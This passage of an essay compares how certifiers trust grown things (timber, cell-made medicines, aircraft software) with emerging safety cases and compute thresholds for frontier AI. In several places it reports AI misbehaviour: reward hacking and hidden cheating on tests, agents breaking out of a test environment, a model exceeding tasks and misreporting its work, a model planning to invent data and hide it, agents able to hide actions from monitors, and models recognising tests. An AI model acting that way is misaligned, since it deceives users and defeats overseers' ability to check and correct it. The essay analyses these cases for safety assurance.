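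Guarding can also make assurance easier. If a learned component makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 uses, and its guard misses one such choice in 1,000, then

chance of harm = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testers could support this figure with about 3,000 clean trials of each component, instead of three million trials of the whole system. But the calculation assumes that the two components fail independently. Suppose both work perfectly in clear weather, but each fails a tenth of the time in fog, and 1 per cent of uses are in fog. Each still fails once in 1,000 uses overall, but they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

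In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A guard that works on a different principle, such as the lift's lock, is therefore usually more valuable than a second network that does the same job.

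Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a guard which needs machine learning should have a simpler guard of its own, and so on until the last guard is conventional and well understood. They accept that developers can combine this with efforts to improve the learned component, but they consider "aligning" an opaque system intractable. That view seems too strong to me, because even an improvement that nobody can fully verify means fewer dangerous choices for the guard to catch. But they are right that a developer who can't show how rare those choices are shouldn't rely on the improvement alone.

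This approach works less well when the guard has to perceive the world. A simple distance sensor can make a car brake for a large object ahead, but it can't detect that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. A guard that can will probably need a trained network too, and fog may cause errors in both networks. Restricting the car to conditions in which its perception works well helps only if something can reliably detect when those conditions have ended.

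Open-ended tasks cause a different problem, because nobody can say exactly what the guard should forbid. A bank can stop an AI assistant from moving more than a set amount of money, but it can't write a simple rule for judging whether the assistant's advice to a customer is good. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking such work will probably take more AI. A capable agent may also interfere with its guard. The model in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, for example, learnt to cheat on the tests that checked its work. The guard should therefore be out of the system's reach, which is hard to arrange if the system's job is to write and run software.

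A guard also needs a safe action to take when it detects a problem. Stopping works for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. If a guard fails, people may still be able to repair the damage and improve the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience. They acknowledge that resilience doesn't directly apply where harm is irreversible, though near misses may give early warning. They also consider threats to humanity's existence remote, and would rather policymakers concentrate on present harms. If such threats are less remote than they think, a guard against them would have to work the first time, because nobody could improve it after a failure.

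## What do certifiers accept as grounds for relying on grown things?

Engineers can put guards around a learned component, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Standards bodies and regulators have made this decision for decades for some grown things, such as roof timber and injected proteins made in living cells, under rules about what evidence is enough. Aviation authorities and AI developers are now writing rules for trained networks. Each field relies on a different mixture of evidence.

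| | Track record | Examination of the present product | Developmental history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural timber | Breaking tests on samples of the same kind | Visible or measurable signs of strength in every plank | Species and growth area, which fix what the signs mean |
| Medicines from living cells | Clinical trials and reports of side effects | Laboratory analysis, with growing weight | The manufacturing process, once decisive |
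| Aircraft software | Tests and flight experience | Checks of the design against its requirements | For learned parts, how developers chose data and trained |
| Frontier AI | Behavioural tests and incident reports | Some reading of internal activity | Training compute, and reviews of data and scoring |

### Timber

Nobody can measure exactly how strong a plank is without breaking it. European sawmills therefore grade planks by signs that go with strength. In visual grading, a trained person looks at the knots, the slope of the grain, the width of the growth rings and any splits. Some grading machines bend the plank slightly. Others strike one end and record how it vibrates. If a plank of length *L* and density *ρ* vibrates lengthwise at frequency *f*, its stiffness is

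*E* = *ρ*(2*Lf*)²

If a four-metre plank has a density of 420 kilograms per cubic metre and vibrates at 650 hertz, its stiffness is about 11,400 newtons per square millimetre. Stiffer planks tend to be stronger, but stiffness typically accounts for only about half the variation in strength.

The grade puts the plank in a strength class. In class C24, the number is the characteristic bending strength in newtons per square millimetre, which means the fifth percentile. About 95 per cent of the planks in the class are at least that strong. If strengths follow a bell curve, then

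fifth percentile = mean − 1.645 × standard deviation

A batch of planks with a mean strength of 40 and a standard deviation of 9.7 has a fifth percentile of about 24, as does a batch with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Both qualify as C24, although planks in the first are on average a quarter stronger. The rule allows variation, but a variable batch gets a lower rating than its average strength would suggest.

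Builders can accept that one plank in 20 falls below the stated strength because they don't load planks to that limit. Under the European design code, an engineer divides the stated strength by 1.3 and multiplies a load such as snow by 1.5. Before allowances for damp and for how long the load lasts, a plank that just meets the stated strength is almost twice as strong as the snow load requires. Weak planks are also scattered through a roof, where stronger neighbours take some of their load. This standard would not suit a trained network well, because all copies of the network share the same weaknesses.

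The grading rules hold only for stated species and growth areas. Norway spruce from northern or central Europe that passes the higher British visual grade goes into class C24. Spruce grown in Britain that passes the same grade goes into C18, because it grows faster there and the wood is usually less dense. As in the example of careful and hurried training routes, what passing an inspection means depends on the history of the thing inspected. To set rules for a new source, researchers have to break samples of several hundred planks.

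Mills that grade by machine can rely more on their own track record. Many European mills use fixed settings that researchers worked out for each species and area. North American mills more often break some planks from each production run and adjust the settings to the results, which is practical when a mill cuts the same few sizes for long periods.

A weakness of the growth-area rule is that the areas often follow national borders, while a tree's strength depends on soil, altitude and how close together foresters planted the trees. Forests also change, so planks researchers broke 30 years ago may not represent the planks mills cut now.

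### Medicines from living cells

A molecule of aspirin has 21 atoms, and a chemist can confirm how they are arranged. Epoetin, which treats anaemia by prompting the bone marrow to make red blood cells, is a chain of 165 amino acids with attached sugars that vary from molecule to molecule. Companies make it in animal cells that carry the human gene for it.

For a long time, laboratories could not describe such medicines well enough to tell whether two batches were the same in every way that mattered. Regulators therefore held that "the process is the product." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the factory as well as the medicine, and a company that changed its process might have to repeat clinical trials.

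Eprex shows why regulators worried about such changes. It was Johnson & Johnson's brand of epoetin outside the United States. It contained albumin, a protein from human blood that kept the drug stable, but European regulators feared it could carry disease. In 1998 the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like substance. Doctors then began to see patients whose immune systems attacked both the drug and the body's own version of it, so their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells. Nicole Casadevall and colleagues described 13 such patients in 2002. Two years later Charles Bennett and colleagues estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years with the new formula and six with the old one.

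At the higher rate, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have had only about a one in six chance of including a case. Researchers at the company later argued that the polysorbate had drawn chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes, and that these chemicals provoked the immune reaction. Others suspected the polysorbate itself, or poor storage. Cases fell sharply after the company coated the stoppers, doctors began injecting the drug into a vein instead of under the skin, and hospitals handled it more carefully. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each one helped.

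A small change in the manufacturing process came before the harm from Eprex, which seems to support the old maxim. But if the stopper explanation is right, every affected syringe contained the fault, and a laboratory that knew what to look for could have found it. The manufacturing record would then have been useful mainly as a warning that something might have changed.

The international guideline ICH Q5E, adopted in 2004, takes a similar approach. A company that changes its manufacturing process compares the medicine made before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar but need not be identical, and the company must know enough to predict that any differences won't affect the medicine's safety or effectiveness. It starts with laboratory analysis and adds studies in animals or people only if the analysis leaves doubt.

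Biosimilars, competitors' copies of these medicines, depend even more on analysis, because the competitor doesn't know the original maker's process. Companies have usually also run a large trial to compare how well the copy and the original work. In draft guidance of October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping this trial for many biosimilars. It said the trials took one to three years, cost $24 million on average, and were less sensitive to differences than laboratory methods.

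Under the FDA's conditions, both medicines have to be highly purified products of cell lines that each descend from a single cell. Laboratories have to be able to characterise both medicines well, and scientists have to understand how the properties they measure relate to the medicine's effect. Companies would still compare how the body absorbs and clears the two products, and assess immune reactions.

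Regulators have therefore relied less on history as characterisation has improved. But a study of a few hundred people would probably miss a reaction as rare as the one to Eprex, and a laboratory can't compare a property that nobody thought to measure. For viruses, regulators still want all three kinds of evidence. Companies choose and test their cell lines, show that the process removes or inactivates viruses, and test the product, because no single test can detect every virus.

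AI regulators probably could not make the same change yet. Scientists know roughly which properties of epoetin matter for its effect, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model's weights.

### Aircraft

Aviation software rules assume that engineers can trace each part of the software to a reason for having it. Under DO-178C, the main standard, developers write down what the software must do, break this into more detailed requirements, and link the code to the requirements it serves and each requirement to tests. If a failure could bring down an aircraft, the tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

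A trained network doesn't fit this scheme. Its developers can trace the code that multiplies and adds, but not an individual weight. Meeting the coverage rule also shows little, because almost any input will run nearly all of the code.

Traceability has limits for designed software too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that components can all meet their requirements and still interact in ways that cause a disaster, especially if a requirement is wrong. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

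Bloomfield and Rushby also note that engineers have long had to use bought-in programs whose development they know little about, known in the trade as "software of uncertain pedigree". In critical systems, engineers put limits and backups around these programs, and Bloomfield and Rushby would do the same with trained networks.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A learned system stops changing when its training ends, so engineers can test and approve a particular version, then assess any retrained version separately. A learning system keeps changing in use, so it soon differs from the version that was approved. The FAA wants to gain experience with simpler, lower-risk uses before moving to harder ones.

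The distinction is useful but not always clear-cut. An assistant built on a language model may have fixed weights and still save notes that affect its later answers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which a machine-learning component will operate, then show that their data is accurate and covers those conditions. They keep separate data for training and testing, document how they trained the model, and check how well it generalises. They test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, since the conversion can change its behaviour.

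Certifiers accept the record of how a network was developed as formal evidence. The developer traces the requirements to the data instead of to lines of code. But even when the records are good, the data and training they describe can produce different networks, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with 50 image networks. The developer still has to test the finished network, and testing can't show that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard.

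EASA has therefore begun with AI in limited roles. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency's first proposed rules cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them. The rules cover both supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described both the framework and a third edition of its detailed guidance as proposals.

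The matching industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has also taken longer than planned. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what such a standard would need. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Publication was planned for December 2025, but that month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave the target as June 2026. The committee also plans to study what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EUROCAE lists a draft of that study as due in June 2027.

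### Safety cases for frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, have no equivalent of an aircraft certificate. In September 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aims to develop this documentation into a full safety case, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

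Many of the guidelines concern how the model is trained. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use AI agents and people to review the training data, and should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. One reason for this rule is that, in a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model penalised for writing about cheating eventually cheated without mentioning it.

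Others concern the model as it is now. Developers should test its alignment and track whether it recognises tests, with limits beyond which training can't go ahead. They should also monitor it in operation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. Like a timber grader, the classifiers detect signs associated with trouble without explaining how the network produces it.

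The guidelines also give people inside the company ways to stop a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to reply. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with some element removed or changed to find the cause, and publish what they learn.

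OpenAI had already held back its largest planned training run in August while smaller runs supplied more evidence of alignment. Using that evidence to decide about the large run works only if the large run develops as the small ones did. A grading rule carried from one forest to another depends on the same kind of similarity.

Evidence about a predecessor can also mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026 because it did worse in alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond a task without asking.

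So far, developers have justified releases mainly in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These rely heavily on behavioural tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports tests of dangerous abilities and thousands of conversations with automated auditors. It also describes experiments in which researchers suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test. The card describes the training data only briefly and in general terms.

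Developers can still use a model's training history to explain behavior they find in testing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's earlier experiments. The developers traced this to published transcripts of the experiment in the training data. An outside auditor without access to that data would have found the behavior much harder to explain.

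### What these documents leave out

Behavioural tests have missed important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, when employees began using it, failed in new ways that earlier evaluations had not caught. The company withdrew the model and built new tests from what it had learnt. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, warned that models may recognise the tests, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

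Incident reports can supply some of the missing track record, but not a failure rate. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, including one about a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* includes the company's caution that the reports don't show how often such misbehaviour occurs. A certifier therefore can't tell from them whether there were six incidents in 1,000 tasks or six in a billion.

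The guidelines for safety cases are also narrow, because they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. thezvi calls them a good list of aims, but worries about the method of listing known risks. He thinks following the whole list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it.

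Safety cases have failed in aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was safe, and relied on that record instead of doing the investigation the safety case was supposed to contain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety cases proposed by AI alignment researchers also have significant limitations, and want to rethink them.

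OpenAI's dissenting reports might guard against the Nimrod problem, but the dissenters and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have already found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

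Customers get even less. A builder can read the strength class stamped on a plank and use it in a calculation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into the safety case for their own system, but that developers don't release one. It also suggests that people's inability to understand a very advanced system is useful information when deciding whether to use it.

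By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment. On this account, the case for continuing to train a model rests largely on how well it is contained.

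### Counting the computation

The law of the European Union gives one fact about a model's history a special role. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model presumably carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit, and using 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. The developer of a model above the limit has to evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add models below the limit to it.

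The threshold is practical because developers can estimate the computation with very little effort before training starts, when there is no model to test. Like a growth area in timber grading, it determines which rules apply, not whether the product is sound. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 on roughly these grounds, as a first filter that should lead to closer examination.

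Sara Hooker objected in the same year that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the computation. A small model may also gain abilities by training on a larger one's answers, or by reasoning for longer when someone uses it. The operation count doesn't reflect what the training data contained, which matters more than the amount of computation for many of the faults described in earlier sections.

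California's law on frontier AI also uses a compute threshold, set ten times higher. Companies have used compute to decide when to run their own tests. OpenAI's first safety framework, as summarised in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called for new tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

Others would rather judge a model by what it can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed limit on computation. In September 2026, Lehane, on behalf of OpenAI, called for mandatory national rules based on capability (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

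InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit.

This would replace a fact about history with a measurement of the finished model, much as the FDA has begun to do with biosimilars. But measuring perplexity is a poorer substitute for that history than analyzing a protein. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them, whereas a regulator can buy a vial of epoetin and send it to an independent laboratory.
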